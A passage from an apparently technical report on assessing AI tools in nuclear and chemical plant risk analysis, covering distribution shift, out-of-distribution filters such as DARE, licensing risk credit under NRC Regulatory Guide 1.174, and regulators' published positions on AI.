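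A human supervisor may not solve the problem. In the report's example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice, and the driver, who can't see the ice, takes over because the car seems too cautious. The Yokkaichi operators who wanted to stop the AI were in a somewhat similar position.

These categories help a developer decide what evidence to collect, but none comes with a failure probability, so the analyst still has to turn that evidence into a demand frequency.

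The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, which includes how conventional safety functions can protect a system that uses AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 contains examples, and comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. For class II software, the new IEC 61508 will therefore depend on a series that was still incomplete a few months before the final vote.

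### Offshore installations

Offshore oil and gas companies also use IEC 61511. Their analysts can replace the round value of 0.1 for an alarm response with a human error probability from Petro-HRA, which accounts for the software interface.

Suppose operators miss an alarm with probability 0.02 when the display is good, and a cluttered display makes this ten times more likely. The HEP becomes 0.2, twice the usual LOPA figure, and the accident frequency in the overfill example doubles to 0.0002 per year. An AI tool that put the urgent alarms first might prevent this increase. If the tool hid the alarm, or a shared sensor kept it from sounding, the operators would have nothing to respond to. The analyst should model that as a separate equipment or software failure, because no interface rating can account for it.

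The Norwegian researchers Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI to enter the shutdown system itself only "in rare cases". They see more immediate uses in helping engineers prepare hazard analyses and classify equipment failures and demands. Such classification could affect a risk model without changing anything on the platform, much as Constellation's report classifier could. If the tool records a real demand as a test, the estimated demand frequency will be too low.

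For the rare cases, they describe an arrangement based on TR 5469. Fixed logic limits the AI's output, and a supervisor can switch to a simple backup that puts the process in a safe state. They propose a human supervisor with separate monitoring software, partly to build trust. Like Winther and Fredriksen's monitor, this arrangement works only if the process changes slowly enough, so a PRA shouldn't credit a person with making a switch that has to happen within seconds.

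They also list work that the IEC 61511 life cycle leaves out, such as preparing training data, checking the AI's performance in operation and deciding when to retrain it. Each task gives people another chance to make a mistake before an accident.

### Why chemical plants moved first

Chemical and nuclear plants both have independent safety systems to catch a controller's mistakes, so these systems can't fully explain the difference between the two industries, though they are the usual explanation. Bye relies on such systems in his tank controller example.

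The Yokkaichi plant also had practical reasons to adopt a new controller. Its operators were adjusting two valves day and night, experienced staff were retiring, and the column was wasting steam. Sakura says the company chose not to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. A large nuclear reactor that runs steadily at full power has less to gain from constant small adjustments.

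Chemical engineers could also learn from the controller's results much sooner. A bad setting often shows up in the liquid level or the product within hours, and a rejected batch costs money but doesn't necessarily endanger anyone. The Japanese government helped by subsidising the trial.

The two industries also expect different levels of reliability. In a LOPA, a controller that fails once in ten years can be acceptable if the other layers are good enough. Bye says nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million and notes that the nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment in its shutdown systems. A nuclear developer may also have to pass a licensing review before trying the controller on a real plant.

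Accidents at chemical plants can also be severe, though. Marszal says that fired heater explosions have killed hundreds or thousands of people. ENEOS Materials began by using AI to control two valves on one column, and its staff would now like to use it in the plant's polymerisation process, which they expect to be difficult. An analyst would then have to reassess how often the controller could cause a demand, which protections share its sensors and how bad an accident could be.

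## Rare transients and the problem of distribution shift

Four years of good results on the Yokkaichi column are a fair guide to how its controller will perform on another ordinary day, but a poor guide to how it will perform in a rare accident. Suppose a tool estimates a reactor's fuel temperature once a minute for a year, making 525,600 estimates. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) If the plant loses its feedwater for 30 minutes and all 30 estimates during that time are wrong, but every other estimate is right, the tool's accuracy for the year is still 99.994 percent.

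An analyst can't use that figure in the PRA, which requires the chance that the tool is wrong given a loss of feedwater. The tool was wrong in every loss of feedwater that year.

Collecting more plant data doesn't help much, because plants run normally for years and almost never have accidents. Developers therefore get most of their accident data from simulators. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) used a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese reactor, because real fault data were hard to obtain. The runs covered steady operation and three types of accident, each with 20 rupture sizes. Every run was at 100 percent power, every fault was in the same coolant loop, and the training and test data came from the same set of runs. A good score on that test is weak evidence of how well the method would diagnose a rupture during start-up or in another loop.

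### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. At a plant, the shift can come from the accident, the sensors or the simulator.

The plant may enter a state that the training data don't cover, such as a pipe break combined with a power failure. The tool then has no similar examples to use, even though the sensors work. *FactoryNet* (2026), a study of industrial robots, found that fault detectors worked within a recording session on the kinds of fault in their training data, but did little better than chance on other kinds.

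Sensors can also fail or drift, giving the tool incorrect readings even when the plant is in a state it would normally handle well. For example, if a level sensor sticks at its normal value during a loss of feedwater, the tool may report that nothing is wrong.

The simulator may also behave differently from the plant. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control, attributes this gap to imperfect simulation of the physics and to changes in the real machine over time that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Suppose that in the simulator a coolant temperature of 540°C goes with fuel at 670°C, but in the real reactor the fuel is at 695°C at that coolant temperature. The tool will report 670°C. This error is especially hard to detect, because the coolant reading is correct and the training data contain many like it.

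A PRA's event trees include many unusual plant states, and its fault trees can include sensor failures. But a PRA normally does not include errors in the simulator used to train an AI adviser. Such an error could affect the advice given in every accident of the type the simulator models incorrectly, at every plant whose adviser was trained on that simulator.

### How DARE scores a prediction

One defence is a filter that compares each new case with the training data and rejects the tool's answer if the case is too far from that data. Shorthill and colleagues describe INL's version, Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), in an appendix to their 2024 report on digital controls. Chen, Bao and Dinh had already proposed a similar filter in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (2023), and they published a journal paper, *Evaluating the reliability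 of machine-learning-based predictions*, in 2024.

DARE works in five steps:

1. It combines the new sensor readings and the tool's prediction into one point.
2. It measures the distance from that point to nearby points in the training data. For each quantity, developers choose an "interpolation length", which controls how far away a training point can be and still support the prediction.
3. It converts each distance into a closeness between 0 and 1.
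4. It averages the closeness of several training points and multiplies the average by the tool's performance on its training data. The result is the reliability score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, it rejects the prediction, and the plant has to use some other method.

With the default settings, the second and third steps simplify to:

*d* = √[ (Δ₁ / *L*₁)² + (Δ₂ / *L*₂)² + … ]

closeness = 0.2^(2*d*)

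Δ is the difference in one quantity and *L* is its interpolation length. Closeness is 1 for an exact match and 0.2 for a training point that differs in one quantity by half that quantity's interpolation length.

Suppose the tool predicts fuel temperature from coolant flow and coolant temperature, with interpolation lengths of 20 kilograms per second and 20°C. Three training points have the same fuel temperature as the prediction but slightly different readings:

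| Difference from the new readings | Distance (*d*) | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg/s | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 2°C | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 4 kg/s and 3°C | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The average is 0.67. If the tool performed perfectly on its training data, the score is also 0.67, and the prediction would pass a threshold of 0.5.

Including the prediction makes the filter stricter. In one of Shorthill and colleagues' examples, many training points lie near a coolant temperature of 520°C and a flow of 350 kilograms per second. A predicted fuel temperature of 690°C still scores zero because none of those points had fuel that hot.

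### DARE's results on NAMAC

Shorthill and colleagues tried DARE on NAMAC's diagnosis network, again with simulated pump failures at Experimental Breeder Reactor II. They trained the network on 125 simulated losses of flow and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulated fuel temperature. Each of the three test sets had 255 new transients and 510,000 predictions.

| Test set | Wrong without DARE | Wrong predictions that DARE accepted | Correct predictions that DARE rejected |
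|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 16% | None | 11% |
| Hotter fuel | 21% | None | 60% |
| Colder fuel | 24% | None | 46% |

The last column gives shares of the correct predictions. For the hotter set, Shorthill and colleagues report 68 percent instead of the 60 percent given here, but their count of 348,923 rejected correct predictions seems to include the 108,590 predictions that another of their tables lists as wrong.

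DARE accepted no wrong predictions. But the 510,000 predictions in each set are a tenth of a second apart and come from only 255 transients, so they are far from independent. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 1.2 percent of transients like those in the first set could still contain a wrong prediction that DARE would accept.

The zero also depends on the interpolation lengths. Shorthill and colleagues tried choosing them automatically, to reject every wrong prediction in the training data and as few correct ones as possible. The lengths for flow and coolant temperature came out slightly longer, at about 27 kilograms per second and 23°C. According to their text, DARE then accepted about 500 wrong predictions on the first test set, but the 2 percent error rate in their table would mean about 8,000. They advise developers to leave a margin by choosing shorter lengths.

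The drawback of this caution is greatest in the hotter accidents, where DARE rejected more than two-thirds of all predictions. Fuel temperature matters most in those accidents, but the crew or controller would usually have to manage without an estimate of it.

Shorthill and colleagues call the score an "instantaneous success rate" and describe it as the probability that a prediction is correct. Their results don't support using it that way in a fault tree. DARE accepted about 755,000 predictions across the three sets, and none was wrong. If each prediction had a 99 percent chance of being correct, about 7,500 would have been wrong. In the hotter set, about 69 percent of the predictions that scored too low for acceptance were correct. The score measures how much training data lies nearby, so an analyst would have to use test results to convert it to a probability.

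### Sensor drift, and what DARE leaves out

Shorthill and colleagues also made the coolant temperature sensor drift upwards by 0.1°C per second, once during steady operation and once during a loss of flow. In the loss-of-flow test, DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, along with 376 correct ones, and accepted 315 correct ones.

At that rate the sensor is off by 20°C after 200 seconds. Ordinary calibration drift is usually far slower, and by the time an accident starts it may look like a fixed error of a few degrees. Such an error could be harder for DARE to catch, because the false reading might match the training data for a milder accident. Shorthill and colleagues also assume that only one input drifts at a time, so their test doesn't cover sensors that drift together.

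The network uses only two of the 14 measurements available from the simulation, and DARE compares only those two and the predicted fuel temperature with the training data. Suppose a sudden rise in power heats the fuel before the coolant above it warms up. Flow and coolant temperature would still look normal, the network would predict a normal fuel temperature, and DARE would find many training points with similar values.

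The tests can't reveal differences between the simulator and the plant either, because the training and test data all came from the same reactor simulation. Shorthill and colleagues say that researchers had checked this simulation against experiments, which is reassuring for losses of flow like those in the experiments.

They state several other limits. The 0.5 threshold was arbitrary. DARE is for models that treat each moment separately, and it might work less well with many inputs or when the importance of an input changes during an accident. It would also reject too many predictions from a model that has learned the underlying physics and can predict well outside its training data. They suggest using the score to calculate risk as new readings arrive, but they haven't done this yet.

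### Screening a fast accident model

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, used a different distance on much longer accidents. They trained a neural network to imitate MAAP, a computer code that simulates severe accidents, because a dynamic simulation may need tens of thousands of runs and MAAP is too slow for that. Their data were 11,000 MAAP runs of one accident in the OPR1000, a South Korean reactor design. In each run, the plant loses the water system that cools its safety equipment, and the simulation covers the next 72 hours.

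The network predicts ten plant variables 15 minutes ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, so errors build up. The average error grew about fiftyfold between the first and last steps. Most runs still matched MAAP well, but about 4 percent were less accurate than predicting each variable's average over the whole accident.

To find the bad runs, Jeong and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a case lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how much each variable normally changes and which variables change together:

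*D* = √[ (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*) ]

*z* is the new case, *μ* is the average, and *Σ* (the covariance matrix) describes the normal spread of the variables and how they vary together. If pressure and temperature have a correlation of 0.8 and both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1.1. If pressure is one standard deviation above average and temperature is one below, the distance is about 3.2, because this combination is much more unusual.

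Mahalanobis distance can miss a gap in the middle of the training data. If developers trained a tool only at 20 and 100 percent power, 60 percent power would be exactly average, so its distance would be zero. DARE would detect such a gap better because it checks for individual training points nearby. Jeong and colleagues found some evidence for this. In an earlier version of their network, error was more closely related to distance from the nearest training points than to Mahalanobis distance.

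They averaged the distance over each predicted accident, accepted the prediction if the average was below a limit, and sent the rest to MAAP. They set the limit with 550 accidents and tested it on another 550, using four separately trained versions of the network:

- The filter accepted about 37 percent of the predictions.
- None of the accepted predictions was worse than the simple average.
- On average, 8.8 percent of the accepted predictions still failed a check on the temperature of the coolant leaving the core. The share varied from about 4 to 13 percent between versions.

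A prediction failed the temperature check if it missed the peak by more than 100°C, was wrong about whether the temperature reached 1,204°C, or was off by more than an hour about when it did. Without the filter, 21 percent of one version's predictions failed. No accepted prediction missed a real crossing of 1,204°C, but the distance was only slightly better than chance at ranking predictions by how likely they were to fail the check.

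Jeong and colleagues warn that a small distance doesn't rule out a large error. The filter measures the network's predicted path, so a wrong prediction of a familiar accident gets a small distance. Averaging over 72 hours can also hide a short, dangerous spike. They don't recommend the network for live advice to operators or for setting safety margins. They chose the limit after comparing several options on the same accidents, so it still needs testing on new ones.

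In a dynamic PRA, an analyst could use the network for a first look at many accidents, but would still need MAAP for nearly two-thirds of them and for any accepted run whose outcome depends on the core temperature.

### What EvoTaskTree's 100 percent means

Language models might seem less vulnerable to distribution shift because their training covers so much text. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of up to 100 percent on "previously unencountered incident scenarios". Its system, EvoTaskTree, uses some language-model agents to work out an emergency response and others to check their work. It stores both right and wrong answers as examples for later cases.

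The agents have three tasks, and the 100 percent comes from the smallest test.

| Task | Practice cases | Test cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the more specific type of event | 10 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| List the event tree's branches in order | 31 | 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Recommend what operators should do | 31 | 7 | 6 of 7 |

With three correct answers out of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With six out of seven, it could be as high as about 52 percent. On the third task, a detailed prompt without the stored examples got five of seven right, one fewer than the full system. The scoring rule for that task is also unclear. Some answers stopped midway, and Xiao and colleagues say they judged "only the first step where an accuracy of 100 % is achieved".

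"Unencountered" means the test cases weren't among the practice cases. All the cases came from 11 standard types of event, such as a steam generator tube rupture or a loss of feedwater. Xiao and colleagues don't say how they divided these types between practice and testing, so a test case may have been another version of an accident in the practice set. The training text of GPT-4o, the model they used, probably also included descriptions of these standard accidents.

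The agents received a written description of the event and, for the last two tasks, an account of how the plant responded. A crew would first have to work this out from its instruments, some of which might be wrong. The test therefore doesn't cover sensor faults or a gap between simulator and plant, and it covers unfamiliar accidents only weakly. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding fault diagnosis in future work. Newer language models would probably do better, but ten test cases are too few to measure by how much.

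### Putting the filter into the risk model

If a plant adds a filter, its risk model still has to include the wrong answers that get through. In a fault tree, misleading advice reaches the crew if the adviser is wrong and the filter misses the error. A filter may catch nearly all the errors from one cause and almost none from another, so multiplying the adviser's error rate by the filter's average miss rate may give the wrong probability.

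Suppose an adviser is wrong in 20 percent of hard accidents, for these reasons:

| Cause of the wrong advice | Share of accidents | Filter misses | Misleading advice reaches the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar plant state | 12% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Sensor fault | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Simulator error | 3% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Total | 20% | 17% | 3.4% |

If the developers test the filter only on unfamiliar states and sensor faults, they will measure a miss rate of about 4 percent. Applying that rate to all the adviser's errors gives 0.9 percent, about a quarter of the correct figure.

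The filter misses most simulator errors because the adviser learned the wrong relationship from the same simulated data that the filter uses to define normal behavior. As with NAMAC's discrepancy checker, the analyst should model the simulator error as one event that affects both. A sensor fault may need the same treatment.

Rejected good advice also belongs in the model. In the earlier adviser example, the crew failed with probability 0.005 after right advice, 0.3 after wrong advice and 0.02 without advice. If the filter also rejects 60 percent of the good advice, as DARE did in the hotter accidents, the crew's HEP is:

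| Arrangement | HEP |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.020 |
| Adviser without a filter | 0.064 |
| Adviser with a filter, using the 4% miss rate from the tests | 0.018 |
| Adviser with a filter, using the miss rate for each cause | 0.025 |

The filter is worth having if the plant uses this adviser. But the incomplete test makes the adviser look slightly helpful in hard accidents, although the crew would do better without the adviser.

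When a learned controller's prediction is rejected, control passes to something else. The PRA must then include a failure probability for the handover and account for handovers being most common in unfamiliar accidents.

### Possible remedies

Developers can train on a wider range of simulated accidents. Shorthill and colleagues suggest using the interpolation length to set the spacing between examples. With two inputs, fewer than 100 combinations would cover NAMAC's training range at a spacing of 20. With all 14 measurements, even five values of each would make about 6 billion combinations, so developers would have to omit most of them.

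Developers can also vary the simulator itself. Accelerator researchers randomly change settings such as magnet strength and noise during training, so that a controller learns to cope with a range of possible machines. Plant developers could do the same with pump speeds, leak sizes and sensor errors. This helps when the simulator has the right physics but uncertain parameter values, but it can't add missing physics, such as a way for steam to block the coolant flow.

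Fitting the simulator to real measurements can narrow the gap, but developers need separate measurements to check the fit. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots, points out that data used to fit a simulator can't show that the fit is accurate. In *FactoryNet*, fault detectors trained in an unadjusted simulation failed on real robots. Fitting the simulation to one fault on one robot fixed the problem for that fault, but this required real examples of the fault, and the improvement did not carry over to another robot. A nuclear plant can have years of normal operating data for fitting its simulator but no measurements from the accident it needs to simulate.

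Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, propose putting a mathematical limit on the gap between a model and the system it represents, and designing the controller to tolerate that gap. If a simple model predicts fuel at 650°C and the gap is never more than 15°C, the controller has to keep the reactor safe even if the fuel is at 665°C. This would suit a PRA well because it puts a number on an otherwise vague concern. But their limit covers the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, which could itself be inaccurate about the real machine. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and wheeled robot.

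Another approach is to attach an uncertainty to each prediction, which Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2026), in a review of machine learning in nuclear engineering, call important but underrated. One method is to train several networks and distrust the answer when they disagree, but they may agree on a wrong answer if they have all learned the same simulator error. Jeong and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range that should contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent of the time. The standard guarantee assumes that the new accident comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, and distribution shift makes that doubtful.

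Developers could check for some of these errors by training a tool on one simulator, MAAP, and testing it on another, MELCOR, which Jeong and colleagues have not yet done. If the tool and its filter both did well on MAAP but the filter accepted many wrong answers on MELCOR, the analyst would have a rough miss rate for simulator errors. That rate could still be too low, because both codes may share a mistaken assumption about an accident that nobody has observed.

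## Deciding how much risk credit a tool receives in licensing

Once a plant has estimated how often its adviser is wrong, it still has to decide how much risk credit to claim in a licence application. Risk credit is the reduction in estimated risk that an analyst or regulator accepts as due to the tool. The credit has to depend on the accident, because the same adviser can lower the risk in one accident and raise it in another.

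In the feedwater example, main and auxiliary feedwater fail together 0.0001 times a year, and the crew then has to start feed and bleed. For simplicity, we assume the pumps and valves for feed and bleed always work, so core damage depends only on the crew. As in the earlier adviser example, the crew fails with probability 0.02 without advice, 0.005 after right advice and 0.3 after wrong advice. Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.

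| What the PRA assumes | HEP | Core damage per million reactor-years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser left out | 0.02 | 2.0 | None |
| Adviser always right | 0.005 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Adviser wrong in 1% of these accidents | 0.008 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Adviser wrong in 20% of these accidents | 0.064 | 6.4 | +4.4 |

A plant that leaves the adviser out of its PRA claims no benefit from it. This is cautious if the adviser is wrong 1 percent of the time, but at 20 percent the PRA shows less than a third of the real risk, because the crew still sees the unmodelled advice.

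### Zero, conservative and full credit

It helps to separate three levels of credit. The names are informal.

| Credit | What the PRA assumes | Evidence the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Right advice brings no benefit, but wrong advice can still do harm | An upper limit on how often the adviser is wrong in this accident, or proof that the crew can't use it then |
| Conservative | Right advice helps, with pessimistic values for wrong advice and the crew's response to it | The same upper limit, plus evidence that right advice helps crews and will be available in this accident |
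| Full | The advice is always right and always available | Enough tests and crew trials to show that the remaining errors barely matter |

Suppose the adviser gets through 300 representative accidents without giving wrong advice. The 3/*n* rule puts its error rate at no more than 1 percent. If the analyst also assumes that crews always fail after wrong advice, the results are:

- Zero credit: 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0298, or 3.0 per million reactor-years
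- Conservative credit: 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.015, or 1.5 per million reactor-years

Zero credit therefore gives a higher risk than leaving the adviser out. Conservative credit reduces the risk by 0.5 per million, a third of the reduction that full credit would give.

The difficult part of conservative credit is showing that correct advice helps. Even to show that aided crews fail less than 2 percent of the time, the plant would need to test about 150 crews and see no failures. A vendor could fairly object that the unaided HEP of 0.02 didn't come from testing 150 crews either. It probably came from a method like SPAR-H. But using a lower HEP for aided crews would reduce the estimated risk, and a regulator can reasonably want better evidence for that than for keeping the unaided HEP.

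Full credit is not achievable for now. Wrong advice would add less than a tenth to the HEP of 0.005 only if the adviser were wrong in fewer than about 0.17 percent of these accidents. Showing that would take nearly 1,800 representative accidents without wrong advice, and supporting the 0.005 directly would take another 600 successful crews.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, last revised in 2018, explains how plants can use a PRA to support a change to their licensing basis, the requirements and commitments behind the licence. It includes limits on how much a change may raise the core damage frequency.

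| Increase per million reactor-years | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 ("very small") | Considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total core damage frequency |
| 1 to 10 ("small") | Considers the change if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider the change |

The guide has a similar set of limits, ten times lower, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early.

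Under the zero-credit assumptions, the adviser adds 0.98 per million, which is just inside the "very small" range. So 300 good tests might be enough to justify installing it, though not nearly enough to justify any credit.

An adviser that is wrong 20 percent of the time adds 4.4 per million, which is in the middle range. A plant that left it out of the PRA would report no increase, and the NRC might never ask about the plant's total. If the probability that crews fail after wrong advice stays at its original value of 0.3, the increase reaches 1 per million when the adviser is wrong in about 8 percent of these accidents, and 10 per million at about 39 percent. If crews always fail after wrong advice, those error rates fall to 2.5 and 12 percent.

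The limits apply to the change in the plant's total risk, and this is only one accident sequence. Three sequences like it would add 13 per million, an increase the NRC would not normally consider. A second such sequence would also take the zero-credit result out of the "very small" range.

Uncertainty causes another problem. The NRC expects plants to compare average values with the limits. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that the adviser is wrong in 1 percent of these accidents, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the figure is 20 percent. The average is:

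0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 1.4 per million reactor-years

That average is lower than the 2.0 without an adviser, so the change counts as an improvement. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the plant has more than tripled the risk from this sequence. Plants should also consider uncertainty under the guide, and a reviewer would want to see both possibilities as well as the average.

Besides the numerical limits, the guide requires a plant to keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and to monitor the change afterwards. An advisory tool that uses the same sensors as the crew weakens the claim that the layers are independent. Monitoring is also difficult because the accident is rare and the software keeps changing.

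### Using the credit to justify another change

A plant may want credit so that it can relax another requirement. Suppose it asks to keep auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service for longer, which doubles the demand for feed and bleed to 0.0002 a year. The plant argues that its adviser offsets the added risk.

| What the PRA assumes about the adviser | Core damage per million reactor-years | Change from 2.0 |
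|---|---|---|
| Not installed | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Always right | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong in 1% of these accidents | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Wrong in 20% of these accidents | 12.8 | +10.8 |

With full credit, the two changes together appear to improve safety. But if the adviser is wrong 20 percent of the time, they increase risk by more than the NRC's upper limit. Too much credit is much more dangerous here than when the plant only installs the adviser, because the plant has also accepted lower pump availability in exchange for a benefit that may not exist.

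In RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), regulators, plant operators and technology companies worked through a hypothetical application for AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the participants considered using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested either checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models, or using the AI only as a second analysis alongside the conventional one.

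An AI tool receives no risk credit if the conventional analysis alone has to justify a proposed change. It receives some credit if the plant can use its answer whenever the physics model doesn't contradict it, and the analyst then has to know how often the tool and the physics model would be wrong together.

### What regulators have published

None of the regulators' work on AI appears to specify how much credit an analyst should give a tool in a PRA. Much of it concerns whether existing rules allow AI at all.

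In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing how well its rules cover AI, and the Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, published the results in October 2024. The NRC says the review covered more than 500 regulatory guides and found the current framework generally sufficient. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found possible gaps in 71 guides, most often because they were written for periodic testing and monitoring done by people. It also found too little guidance for evaluating calculations that use AI. Rules on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness call for physics-based models, so a model learned purely from data could conflict with them.

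Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, described the regulations as "fairly flexible" towards AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). That flexibility may help a plant get permission to install an AI adviser, but it doesn't help the analyst choose a human error probability.

An NRC working group then considered how to address the gaps. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists the institute's six recommendations, which include guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design. Both would help with credit, although Dennis does not discuss credit in a PRA. Of the nine approaches the group compared, it preferred options such as a desk guide for staff or one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It least favored writing new regulations, relying on outside AI standards, revising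 the guides one by one or changing nothing. Dennis says that without guidance, applicants and reviewers have trouble judging whether an application is complete.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), comes closer to addressing the question, though it is neither a set of requirements nor formal guidance. It sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be, but makes no claim about how to quantify the risk. The news site MeriTalk quotes a blunter statement in an article that seems to describe the same paper: "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component".

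Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because representative tests can give an upper limit, as the 300 accidents did. But regulators haven't agreed on what makes tests representative, so a plant can't yet count on any regulator accepting that limit.

For tools whose failure could seriously affect safety, the three regulators distinguish between output that people can check before acting and output that they can't check within a reasonable time. An adviser's output could fall into either group depending on the accident. A crew with two hours to start feed and bleed can check a diagnosis against other instruments, but a crew with ten minutes may not be able to. An analyst could therefore justify giving the tool some credit in the slow accident and none in the fast one.

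The regulators also give the example of a control-room adviser, for which they know of no specific standards. They would expect the plant to find the closest existing standards, identify what those don't cover and deal with the remaining risk. In another example, an offline AI tool recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often.

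The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a report on using AI in nuclear plants in 2025. The French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur says the IAEA treats AI as an aid under strict human control. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls the report a broad introduction that covers data, explainability, the human interface and other topics. Neither account mentions PRA credit. The IAEA has been preparing a second document on safety and security.

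At an IAEA conference in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy suggested that AI could reduce human involvement in running and managing a plant to 5 percent, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Such a plant would depend on AI far more than one where AI only advises the operators, and its developers couldn't avoid the question of how much risk credit the AI should receive by leaving it out of the PRA.

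### What the sandboxes found

The UK has tested its approach in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies discuss a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency ran the first one in 2023, on plant maintenance and on robots in confined spaces. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that they recommended comparing the benefits of AI with those of traditional technology, understanding how reliable the AI is and introducing it in phases.

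ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second project, on two uses of AI to analyse images. ONR found no fundamental conflict with the existing rules, though it says the findings are not a formal regulatory position. In some cases, later steps in the work could catch some of the AI's mistakes, which made safety less dependent on the AI.

Operators of British plants have to show that they have reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. ONR says that established risk assessment methods still work for systems that include AI, but that the assessment should cover the system's whole life and compare it with the alternatives. It admits that there is often little real-world data for that comparison. The analyst also has no standard for judging the AI's failures if nobody has fully defined what it is supposed to do.

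ONR suggests that plants may need extra protection during commissioning and early operation, until the risks are better understood. For an AI adviser, this could mean starting with zero credit and having a second person diagnose the accident without seeing the advice. The plant could later apply for conservative credit, but should base the application on accident tests and crew trials, not on a first year without incidents.

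ONR reports, in a summary of research it commissioned, that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have serious consequences. ONR is more hopeful about combining AI with conventional technology, and says that good system design may make an adequate safety case possible for some uses.

The RegLab participants reached a similar view in 2026. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they wanted AI systems to support their answers with "quantifiable, auditable justifications", but considered explanations insufficient where a failure could seriously affect safety. Explanations also seem insufficient for risk credit, because the analyst would still have to measure how often they help the crew notice a mistake. The participants recommended new guidance on testing, the practical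 limits of AI and managing the remaining risk. That guidance could eventually cover PRA credit, but neither NEA's summary nor the Nuclear News account mentions such credit.

### The NRC's next strategy

The NRC plans to publish a new AI strategy, but it may not settle the matter either. At an agency workshop on 15 September 2026, officials said the strategy was a few months away, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, spoke mostly about the NRC's own use of AI, such as saving inspectors time on paperwork. She said the agency needs to understand what a tool used by plants does, what evidence supports it and "how it could fail".

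The most visible change since then has been in vocabulary. Under an executive order of 29 September, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on 29 October. The latest strategy on that page was still the one from September 2025, which the NRC wrote largely to meet federal requirements for its own use of AI.

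### Putting the safety claim on conventional systems

If there is no agreement on how much credit an AI tool deserves, a plant can try to make its safety case without claiming any for it. Winther and Fredriksen propose an architecture for this, in which a monitor can return control from the AI to a conventional controller. The plant uses the AI to improve performance and claims credit only for the equipment around it.

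In a car, for example, adaptive cruise control can use AI to drive more smoothly because a separate collision-avoidance system handles the danger. That system can use radar and simple rules. If the designers used AI there too, they would have to prove that the AI was safe.

Winther and Fredriksen think it would be very hard to prove that an AI tool is good enough. They cite research from the early 1990s showing that testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical software needs. The alternative is to look inside the AI or restrict how it learns, which limits what it can do. Their argument is weaker for an advisory tool, which needs far fewer tests than a shutdown system.

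For a learned controller, the proposal fits well into a PRA, because analysts can treat the AI's mistakes as initiating events and already have methods for the conventional equipment. Bye supports assigning the safety claim this way and wants the requirements for the whole system to stay the same whatever technology it uses.

The proposal is much less useful when the AI advises people. Winther and Fredriksen leave human-AI interaction out of their paper. Their monitor can take control of a valve from a learned controller within one control cycle, but it can't undo a wrong diagnosis that an operator has accepted. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight", and an operator who relies on the adviser to understand the plant may not have enough insight to overrule it.

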